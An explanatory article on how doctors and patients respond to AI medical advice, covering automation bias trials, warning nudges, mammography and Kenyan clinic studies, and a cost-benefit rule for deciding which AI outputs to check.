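*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, tested whether errors in AI advice mislead doctors who have been trained to use AI. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers offered unaltered recommendations to a randomly chosen half of the physicians. They offered the other half recommendations that contained inserted errors for three of the six cases.

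The physicians who were offered flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after statistical adjustment. The unadjusted averages were 73.3% and 84.9%. Physicians offered flawed advice chose the right main diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages understate the effect of the errors because they include three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the other cases, and the physicians given it still chose the right main diagnosis in about 62% of those cases. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average.

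Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source, such as a textbook or a colleague, would also lower physicians' scores, and nobody would call that automation bias. The objection is fair, because the trial compared wrong AI advice with right AI advice. The trial shows that errors could still mislead physicians who had taken the course, but not that they deferred to the advice because it came from AI.

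To separate the two explanations, researchers could add two control groups that receive the same right or wrong recommendations, but attributed to a senior colleague. Suppose wrong advice lowers doctors' scores by 14 points when they believe it comes from AI. If it also lowers them by 14 points when they believe it comes from a colleague, the reply is correct. If it lowers them by only five, the other nine points are due to the AI label. Another group with no advice would show whether wrong advice is worse than none.

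Gaube and colleagues ran a similar experiment with human-written advice, but labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever the label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). This supports the reply, although a language model's fluent prose might still persuade doctors more than a colleague's would. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy below its unaided level, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

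Wrong advice harms patients whichever explanation is right, but the remedy may differ. If doctors defer to AI because they overestimate it, accurate information about its performance should help. If they would follow any plausible advice, they need a specific reason to doubt the answer in front of them.

### Warning doctors about doubtful answers

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested both remedies together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to evaluate six cases with or without a "nudge". All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of its advice on each case, displayed as a number and a traffic light. The researchers produced each rating by averaging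 the ratings of three language models from different families.

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial. The trial cannot show which part of the nudge worked, but the rating for each case was probably more useful than the benchmark score, because a benchmark score does not identify which three recommendations are wrong.

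The two trials used different models, and the later one had no comparison group that received error-free advice, so their results don't show that the nudge recovers about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial.

The traffic light may also work less well on errors that ChatGPT makes on its own. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other models to share the errors. In everyday use, several models might have learned the same outdated guideline and rated advice based on it green. A doctor who had come to rely on the light might then be less likely to notice the error than a doctor without one. A better test would include errors that the rating models miss and measure how often doctors catch them.

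### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

Another way to protect a doctor's judgement is to ask for it before showing the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to decide before seeing it. A study led by Orson Xu at Columbia University, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, found a similar pattern in the diagnosis of skin conditions. An earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), reports experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians.

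Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians' accuracy generally held steady when the AI was wrong, even if it gave a convincing explanation. But they deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially when a language model's explanation came with the answer. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

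In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found no such advantage in judging first. They randomly assigned 70 US clinicians to analyze written cases either before or after seeing an analysis by a custom version of GPT-4. The system then compared the two analyses and pointed out disagreements. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher.

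The two results are compatible. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in their AI's advice, and the AI scored 87% on its own, so clinicians who deferred to it usually did well. Xu and colleagues could examine what happened when the AI was wrong. Seeing the AI's answer first may therefore raise a doctor's average score but make the doctor worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A hospital that wants an independent check should care most about how doctors perform when the AI is wrong.

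Even clinicians who judged a case before seeing the AI's analysis sometimes gave up good answers. After they saw it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of all cases).

A doctor who makes a diagnosis first can also influence the AI by showing it their answer. When clinicians in the trial pasted in their three possible diagnoses, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three in 48% of sampled cases. When the AI went first, its list included all three of the clinician's later diagnoses in only 3%. The AI had instructions to disregard the clinician's answer, but these did not always work. A doctor who wants a second opinion should therefore record a diagnosis where the AI cannot see it and compare the answers afterwards.

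Among clinicians who followed the instructions, those who judged each case before seeing the AI's answer spent an average of 723 seconds on it, compared with 631 for those who saw the answer first. The extra minute and a half may be reasonable for a difficult diagnosis, but perhaps not for a repeat prescription.

### Can patients detect errors?

Lay people are at a greater disadvantage because they have less medical knowledge to judge answers with. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a language model's explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both changes are measured from the same starting point, the explanations help on average only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (0.62 × 13 ≈ 0.38 × 21). A more accurate AI would pass that threshold without making its users any better at recognising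 its errors.

In a study from the MIT Media Lab, 300 people rated answers to medical questions without knowing who had written them. They rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and said they would follow the AI answers at similar or higher rates, according to DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025). The headline is slightly misleading, because participants could not have been deferring to AI without knowing which answers it wrote. They found the inaccurate answers themselves convincing, so a label saying "written by AI" might not be enough to protect them.

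People can also get poor results from a chatbot that performs well on its own. Bean and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the scenarios directly, chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using their usual sources. Users often left out important details, and sometimes did not accept the right condition when the chatbot mentioned it. A company that reports only how its chatbot performs on its own will greatly overestimate the results its customers get.

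Popularity and reviews don't help people choose a medical chatbot that hallucinates less, either. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) tested custom medical chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store. Among the 1,000 most used, four measures of hallucination had almost no correlation with the number of conversations or with positive or negative reviews. The correlations were all between −0.05 and 0.08, where zero means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

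This evidence is weaker than it looks. The number of reviews a chatbot received depended almost entirely on how many people used it, so it could hardly have tracked accuracy as well. The researchers also asked each chatbot the same question five times, and a score based on so little medical content may not reflect the chatbot's general reliability. Still, reviews could plausibly be uninformative, because someone who follows wrong advice about a rash may recover anyway and leave five stars.

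### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting correct advice. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) called one form of this "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people chose to bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistaken ones, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports a similar finding by Madhavan and Wiegmann, that people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate.

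The same pattern may occur in medicine, although these experiments did not test doctors with language models. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI suggested the right diagnosis, so they failed to follow good advice in more than a third of those cases. Their accuracy fell to 40% when the AI was wrong. The same clinicians relied on the AI too little in some cases and too much in others.

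Early experience may determine whether reviewers more often accept wrong outputs or reject right ones. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. A doctor who finds an invented allergy in an AI scribe's first note might reject later drafts that are accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A hospital could therefore show new users a representative mix of right and wrong outputs instead of a polished demonstration.

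An error-detection test should count both kinds of failure, because rejecting good advice can cancel the benefit of catching bad advice. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and makes the right decision instead, but wrongly rejects a share *r* of its good advice. Review improves accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *r*.

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its errors, review corrects five decisions in every 100. But if the reviewer also rejects more than about 5.6% of the AI's correct advice, review adds more errors than it removes. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that threshold falls to just over 0.5%. As tools improve, reviewers need to become more selective about what they reject, although a hospital may reasonably accept a few extra minor mistakes to prevent one fatal one.

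### Which forms of review deserve credit

Human review of AI drafts should not count as a safeguard unless someone has measured how many errors the reviewers catch. Physicians studied by Biro and colleagues missed two-thirds of faulty drafts. If the hospital's reviewers do as well, about 67 of every 100 serious errors in the drafts will remain in the signed versions. A training course is not enough either, since many of the physicians studied by Qazi and colleagues followed the planted errors despite 20 hours of instruction.

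Requiring doctors to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's has better support for diagnosis, provided that the AI is not given their answer. It is harder to apply to clinical notes, because a doctor who wrote a full note first would have no use for the AI scribe. Instead, the doctor could jot down the patient's allergies, drugs, diagnosis and plan, then look for each in the draft. Fox and colleagues found that software detected omissions better when it listed the facts in a transcript and checked the note for each one. A hospital would have to test whether a similar method helps doctors.

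Giving reviewers an easy way to check a claim is also promising. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. Links from a note to the transcript would meet that condition, as would a link to a court opinion for a lawyer working through the four-step source check, but a paragraph explaining why the AI is confident would not.

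Automated warnings deserve credit for the errors they have been shown to catch. Fox and colleagues' most sensitive practical method flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. If a doctor caught a third of the omissions that it missed, the two together would catch

1 − (1 − 0.369) × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.58,

or 58%. But doctors may read unflagged notes less carefully, so the hospital has to test the doctor and the software together. It also has to use its own notes, because none of the flagging thresholds that Fox and colleagues set on their test notes carried over to notes from commercial scribes.

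When patients use a chatbot alone, their own scrutiny should count for very little as a safeguard. Many cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, and a warning to "check important information" does not give them the knowledge to do so. A company that offers medical advice to the public has to show that people make safe decisions with its product, even when its answers are wrong.

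## Comparing results with and without AI

An AI tool's error rate alone does not show whether a hospital should use it. A tool that misses one tumour in five helps patients if radiologists currently miss one in four, but not if they miss one in ten. The hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with the tool to their outcomes without it, when they might see a specialist, a tired junior doctor or nobody.

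### How often people make mistakes without AI

One sound estimate of error without AI comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report that radiologists without AI detected 73.8% of cancers and so missed about 26% (95% confidence interval 22% to 31%). The researchers counted as misses the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, so they did not need a second opinion on the scans. The figure probably overstates the radiologists' mistakes, since some of these cancers would have been invisible or not yet present on the day of the scan.

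Estimates for the same task can differ widely. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography software, covers 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The first person to read each scan detected 43.7% of cancers. The study measured one reader instead of two and followed the women for 39 months, which left more time for new cancers to appear and count as misses.

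In primary care, what happens to a patient later often doesn't reveal the right diagnosis, so researchers ask other doctors to judge. In a Kenyan audit, Agweyu and colleagues report a safety concern in 37% of the notes that clinicians wrote before consulting the AI (95% confidence interval 35% to 40%), including a wrong diagnosis in 8%. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study of the same group of clinics, reports that AI reduced diagnostic errors by 16%, or one fewer error for every 18 visits. The 16% and one-in-18 figures together imply that clinicians without AI made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits.

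The gap between 8% and a third may be partly due to different definitions, since the audit counted a wrong diagnosis only if it raised a safety concern. A company could make its tool look better than clinicians by quoting the highest human error rate it can find. Comparing the two is fair only if the same reviewers apply the same definition of an error to similar patients.

For some patients, the alternative to AI is no care. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Someone who cannot reach a clinic might reasonably accept a tool that makes more mistakes than a doctor. But a tool can also be worse than no care, because many minor illnesses pass without treatment, and false reassurance could persuade someone with a serious illness not to make a long journey to hospital.

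### What each kind of evidence can show

The table ranks five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, according to how directly each shows whether a tool helps patients.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exam scores | Whether the model knows medical facts and can apply them to a tidy question | Whether it copes with real cases |
| Written cases | Whether it reasons well about a patient whom someone else has described | Whether it would obtain the right information itself |
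| Running unseen beside normal care | How often it errs on a hospital's own patients | How clinicians would respond to it |
| Randomized trials of decisions | Whether clinicians make better decisions with it | Whether patients end up healthier |
| Randomized trials of patient outcomes | Whether patients do better | Whether the result holds elsewhere or for a later version |

Companies often publicise results from written cases. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's new diagnosis tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. This is good evidence that the tool can solve hard diagnostic problems, but it does not show how the tool would perform in a clinic where most patients have common complaints and some forget to mention their main symptom.

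Running an AI tool in the background can expose problems before they affect anyone. After testing Google's mammography software on old scans, researchers ran it at 12 British sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it influence care. The new data differed enough from the old that the software needed a new threshold for flagging scans. If the sites had used the original threshold for real decisions, they might have recalled too many or too few women.

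Trials need a control group because people can improve for reasons unrelated to the tool. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial in which 82 doctors in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three written cases. Half could use Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the European Union. These doctors put the right disease first in 22% of cases before they consulted it and 33% afterwards, but the doctors in the other group, who used their normal resources, got 35% right.

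Prof. Valmed saved time. Its users took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others. It also seems to have made them overconfident, because their average confidence was 57% but only 33% of their answers were right. The test covered just three diseases, so a different three might have reversed the result on accuracy.

A study's higher place in the table does not make up for a poor match with how the hospital will use the AI. A hospital may learn less from a randomized trial with three written cases than from carefully running the AI on thousands of its own patients with the output hidden from clinicians. Strong evidence also takes years to collect. The Swedish mammography trial enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its results on cancers between screenings in 2026, so hospitals will usually have to judge the newest models on weaker evidence.

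### The Swedish mammography trial

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors interpret images comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. In the Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. The software sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists look for cancers. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

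| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap in sensitivity (*p* = 0.031). False alarms affected about 15 women per 1,000 in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not bring more of them. The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

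The 12% reduction in cancers between screenings was not statistically significant. There were about 82 such cancers in the group screened with AI and 93 in the group screened without it, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to consider AI no worse than standard screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result only just met that test.

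The rise in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to patients. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, while only 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings. Even without that drop, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%, because 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) = 0.78.

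Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may have spared those women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis and treating them was unnecessary. The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up could still show otherwise, and the trial has not shown whether AI reduces deaths from breast cancer. The Swedish Cancer Society, the Confederation of Regional Cancer Centres and the Swedish government funded the trial, so it did not depend on a software company's money.

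The trial supports using this system in the same way in a similar screening programme. It provides weaker evidence for another company's mammography software and very little evidence about chatbots. The trial's software did the same narrow task every time, and researchers could later compare its results with the cancers that women developed. A chatbot receives a different question from every user and may invent facts in its answer. Radiologists can ignore a mark on a scan if they see nothing there, but a doctor may need to look up several sources to check a paragraph of a chatbot's advice.

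Another classifier reduced deaths in a randomized trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes how the software analysed the electrocardiograms of 15,965 hospital patients and warned physicians about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients had died in the group whose physicians received the warnings, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The reduction occurred mainly among patients the software had classed as high risk, as expected if the warnings caused it.

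### Early trials of doctors with GPT-4

The first randomized trials of doctors with language models used written cases. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their normal resources, such as Google, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

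Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, which is consistent with a useful gain or a small loss. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, yet the physicians gained little from using it. Some may have asked it poor questions or rejected its good answers. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they used a prompt they had refined in advance and pasted in a complete summary that clinicians had prepared. GPT-4's lead over physicians working without it could also be anywhere from two to 30 points.

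In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and others then studied decisions about treatment and further tests. The 92 physicians in this trial received information about five cases in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it.

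The physicians with GPT-4 may have done better partly because they wrote more. Adjusting for the length of their answers reduced the gain to 3.7 points. Graders also gave credit for right answers without penalizing wrong ones, so a physician could gain by adding plausible suggestions from the chatbot. Penalizing wrong answers might have reversed the result if the added suggestions had been dangerous, but a separate check found similar rates of potentially severe harm in the two groups' answers (7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without).

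AI recommendations can be expensive even when they are harmless. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) found that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose. Scoring that rewards every reasonable test would not penalize this extra cost, which patients and insurers would have to pay.

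Both GPT-4 trials are now mainly of historical interest. They used a model from 2023, and 14 of the 50 physicians in the diagnosis trial had used a language model at most once. One of that trial's authors worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, but the disappointing result gives little reason to suspect bias in the company's favour.

Later studies have found a small average benefit. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis that combines 15 studies covering 498 physicians. According to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), an update to June 2026 covers 42 studies and finds an improvement of 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). This would move a doctor of average accuracy without AI from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

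Goh and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 16.2 points when they planned the diagnosis trial, so an improvement of 0.22 standard deviations would equal about 3.6 points. That is well within their confidence interval, so their trial and the later average do not conflict. The average barely changed when the number of studies nearly tripled, but the benefit varied considerably between specialties and models. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings, so they cannot show how much patients would gain.

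### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs the clinics in the Kenyan audit, later replaced the tool's advice button with automatic checks. The newer version, still based on GPT-4o, checked the record as clinicians typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the newer version of the AI tool. Independent physicians who reviewed visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. A language model that reviewed the visits reported a larger reduction in treatment errors, 22%. This difference is a reason for caution about studies in which only AI grades the results.

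The reviewing physicians saw the records but not the consultations. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. Some clinicians may have asked better questions, while others may have written down answers they would previously have left out. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Ten of the paper's 18 authors worked at Penda and seven at OpenAI, so both organisations had an interest in a good result.

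*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that measured patient outcomes in Penda's clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants telephoned the patients after three and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. A panel of physicians then decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital, a missed diagnosis or death. PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored the trial, and some of the authors worked for PATH or Penda.

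Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The study's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

The raw figures slightly favour care without AI, while the adjusted ones favour the tool. They can differ in this way because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the other group. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman for unrelated reasons, the AI group's total would look worse even if the tool helped at every clinic. Separate estimates for the 16 clinics favoured the tool at 14 of them, although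 each was very uncertain.

The trial was large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which would have been a remarkable effect for a tool that only gives advice. Detecting a modest change in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions might take over 100,000 patients. A bigger trial could establish a small benefit, or show that there is none. Two weeks of follow-up was also too short to show whether better treatment of conditions such as high blood pressure prevented later illness.

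The clinicians wrote better notes with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that a note contained an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. However, they could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the improvement may partly reflect the AI's writing. The trial found no clear change in how often they prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, but they spent about 15 US cents less per patient on antibiotics, while the model cost four cents.

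Clinicians may also have missed some of the tool's potential benefit by disregarding good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red signal and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in just 28%. A version that made the reasons for its advice clearer might help more patients, but clinicians who learned to accept more of the advice would probably also accept more of the tool's mistakes.

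Other trials in real clinics have measured outcomes less directly related to patients' health, such as consultation length. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 people in western China to use a chatbot on their own before seeing a specialist, to use it with help from staff, or to see the specialist without using it. The chatbot took a medical history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes on average for people who used it on their own, compared with 4.4 for those who didn't use it. Including the time specialists spent reading the reports, the total was about 24% shorter.

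Patients who used the chatbot also found it easier to communicate with the specialist, but they knew they had used it, which may have influenced their ratings. Specialists rated its reports far above the standard ones, but those contained only the patient's age and sex. A comparison with a good referral letter might have shown no advantage. One author worked for the technology company Tencent. The trial did not measure whether patients recovered sooner, so if a specialist saved time by missing something, that would still have counted as a success on the main measure of time.

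*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial of 66 emergency physicians in San Diego, some of whom received feedback from a language model on their treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The trial's main outcome was compliance with an official quality measure, and its secondary outcomes included deaths within 30 days. Even a worthwhile reduction in deaths would be hard to detect with so few physicians at two emergency departments.

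### How new errors can accompany less harm

An AI tool can introduce mistakes that no clinician would make and still leave patients safer overall. In the Kenyan audit, the model misread some clinical abbreviations. But it also flagged that a 25-year-old woman's blood results suggested anaemia when the clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose, and the clinician added this to her record. The table converts the audit's results into counts per 1,000 patient visits.

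| Per 1,000 visits | Number |
|---|---|
| Clinician's original note raised a safety concern | 372 |
| Risk in the original note reduced or removed after AI advice | 80 |
| AI gave potentially harmful advice | 78 |
| Harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final note | 46 |

The AI gave harmful advice almost as often as it helped reduce an existing risk. Clinicians rejected some of the bad advice, so the final notes contained 46 new problems per 1,000 visits. Over the same number of visits, 80 existing problems became less serious or disappeared. If every problem mattered equally and each improvement removed the whole risk, the number of problems would have fallen by 34, about 9% of the original 372.

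The tool would have increased total harm if the average new problem did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as the average old one (80 ÷ 46). The audit's physician reviewers rated about a quarter of the concerns in the original notes as severe or life-threatening, and about a third of the harmful AI recommendations as major. The two scales are not equivalent, so these ratings cannot show which problems were worse.

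The audit also had no control group. Clinicians might have corrected some of the 80 problems just by rereading their notes, so the audit may overstate how much the AI helped. The later trial avoids this difficulty by comparing similar patients with and without the tool, but it could not establish whether the tool had a net benefit.

Total errors can also fall while some patients fare worse. Suppose 900 of a clinic's 1,000 patients speak the local language and 100 need an interpreter. Without AI, clinicians make serious errors in the care of 90 patients who speak the language and 10 who need an interpreter. With AI, those numbers become 60 and 20. The total has fallen from 100 to 80, but patients who need an interpreter are now twice as likely to suffer a serious error. If the clinic counted errors by group, it could keep using the tool for the 900 patients who speak the language while it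 looked for a safer way to treat the other 100.

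## Deciding how far to rely on a tool

Doctors don't have time to check every line of an AI tool's output against its source, so a clinic has to decide which outputs to check and what results would make it stop using the tool.

### When an output is worth checking

It is worth checking an output if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the output contains an error, *d* is the chance that the check catches it, *H* is the harm a missed error does and *C* is the cost of checking. Without a check, the average harm is *p* × *H*. With one, the clinic pays *C* and still suffers *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H* from the errors that get through. The difference in harm is *p* × *d* × *H*, so the check pays for itself if that is more than *C*.

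Suppose a check costs $10 of a doctor's time and catches half of all errors, and a missed error does $5,000 of harm. If 1% of outputs contain an error, each check prevents an average of $25 of harm and is worth making. If only 0.1% do, each check prevents $2.50 and is not worth making. The break-even error rate is *C* ÷ (*d* × *H*), which here is $10 ÷ (0.5 × $5,000), or 0.4%. A trial of 300 outputs with no errors would not justify giving up the check, because by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The clinic would need about 750 outputs without an error to show that the rate was below 0.4%.

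Assigning a value to an injury is uncomfortable, but a doctor who skips a check to see another patient makes the same trade-off implicitly. Rough figures are often enough because the parts of a note differ so much. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Part of the note | *p* | *d* | *H* | *p* × *d* × *H* | *C* | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and drug doses | 0.5% | 0.8 | $20,000 | $80 | $3 | Yes |
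| Timing of minor symptoms | 2% | 0.5 | $500 | $5 | $6 | No |
| Hobbies and holidays | 5% | 0.5 | $20 | $0.50 | $2 | No |

The part with the fewest errors is the only one worth checking, because its errors do the most harm.

The rule can also help a clinic choose between checks. Suppose reading a note costs $3 and catches 35% of major errors, while comparing it with the transcript costs $9 and catches 70%. If a missed error does $5,000 of harm, the comparison is worth the extra $6 when more than about 0.34% of notes contain a major error. Between about 0.17% and 0.34%, reading alone is the better choice, and below 0.17% even reading costs more than it saves.

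Whether to use the tool at all is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on the doctor's own error rate. With the original figures and a 1% error rate for the tool, each draft costs the clinic $10 for the check and an average of $25 in missed errors, or $35 in total. Writing the note herself might take the doctor only $20 worth of time, but if one in 200 of her notes contains an equally harmful error, they cost an average of $45 each, and the tool is worth using.

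### Where the rule breaks down

The rule is least reliable for rare catastrophes. If a missed error would kill a patient and the clinic values that harm at $10 million, the same $10 check is worth making whenever the chance of an error exceeds one in 500,000. To show that the chance was lower, the clinic would need about 1.5 million notes without such an error, which would take 30 years at 50,000 notes a year, so the decision would rest on a probability the clinic could not measure. It is safer to make the worst errors impossible where that can be done, for example by having the prescribing system reject any dose above a fixed maximum.

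Averages can also hide harm to one group. Suppose 5% of patients need an interpreter, and the chance of an error is 2% in their notes and 0.1% in everyone else's. The average is about 0.2%, which is below the 0.4% threshold, so a clinic that used the average would check nobody's notes. For the patients who need an interpreter, each check would prevent $50 of harm at a cost of $10. Calculating separately for each group, with error rates from a subgroup audit, would solve this problem, but it would not settle whether it is fair to accept more harm to a few patients in return for saving time on the rest.

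If no check would catch an error, *d* is zero and checking is never worthwhile, however dangerous the error. The output can still be unsafe to use. If the errors come from false oximeter readings, for example, the clinic has to measure oxygen another way or keep the tool away from decisions that depend on oxygen levels.

The clinic also has to measure *d* by testing the people who will do the checking. It should repeat that test as the tool improves, because rarer errors are easier to overlook.

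### An AI scribe in one clinic

Suppose a clinic with ten doctors and 200 consultations a day is considering an AI scribe. The clinic begins by writing down what the scribe may do. It may draft notes for ordinary consultations, but it may not suggest diagnoses or write referral letters. It may not draft notes for visits with an interpreter until the clinic has tested it on enough of these visits.

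In the first test, doctors write their own notes as usual while the scribe drafts a separate set that the doctors never see. Two clinicians who did not treat the patients then compare both sets with recordings of 300 consultations, made with the patients' consent. They find major errors in 30 of the scribe's drafts (10%) and 18 of the doctors' notes (6%), so the drafts are not good enough to file unedited.

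The clinic then runs a four-week pilot in which doctors edit and sign the drafts. Reviewers check 300 of the signed notes and find major errors in 12 (4%). This is lower than the doctors' original 6%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With samples of this size, the signed drafts could have an error rate anywhere from about 5.5 points lower to 1.5 points higher than the doctors' own notes. If the clinic can accept the risk of a higher error rate and the scribe saves enough time, the clinic has a reasonable case for adopting it.

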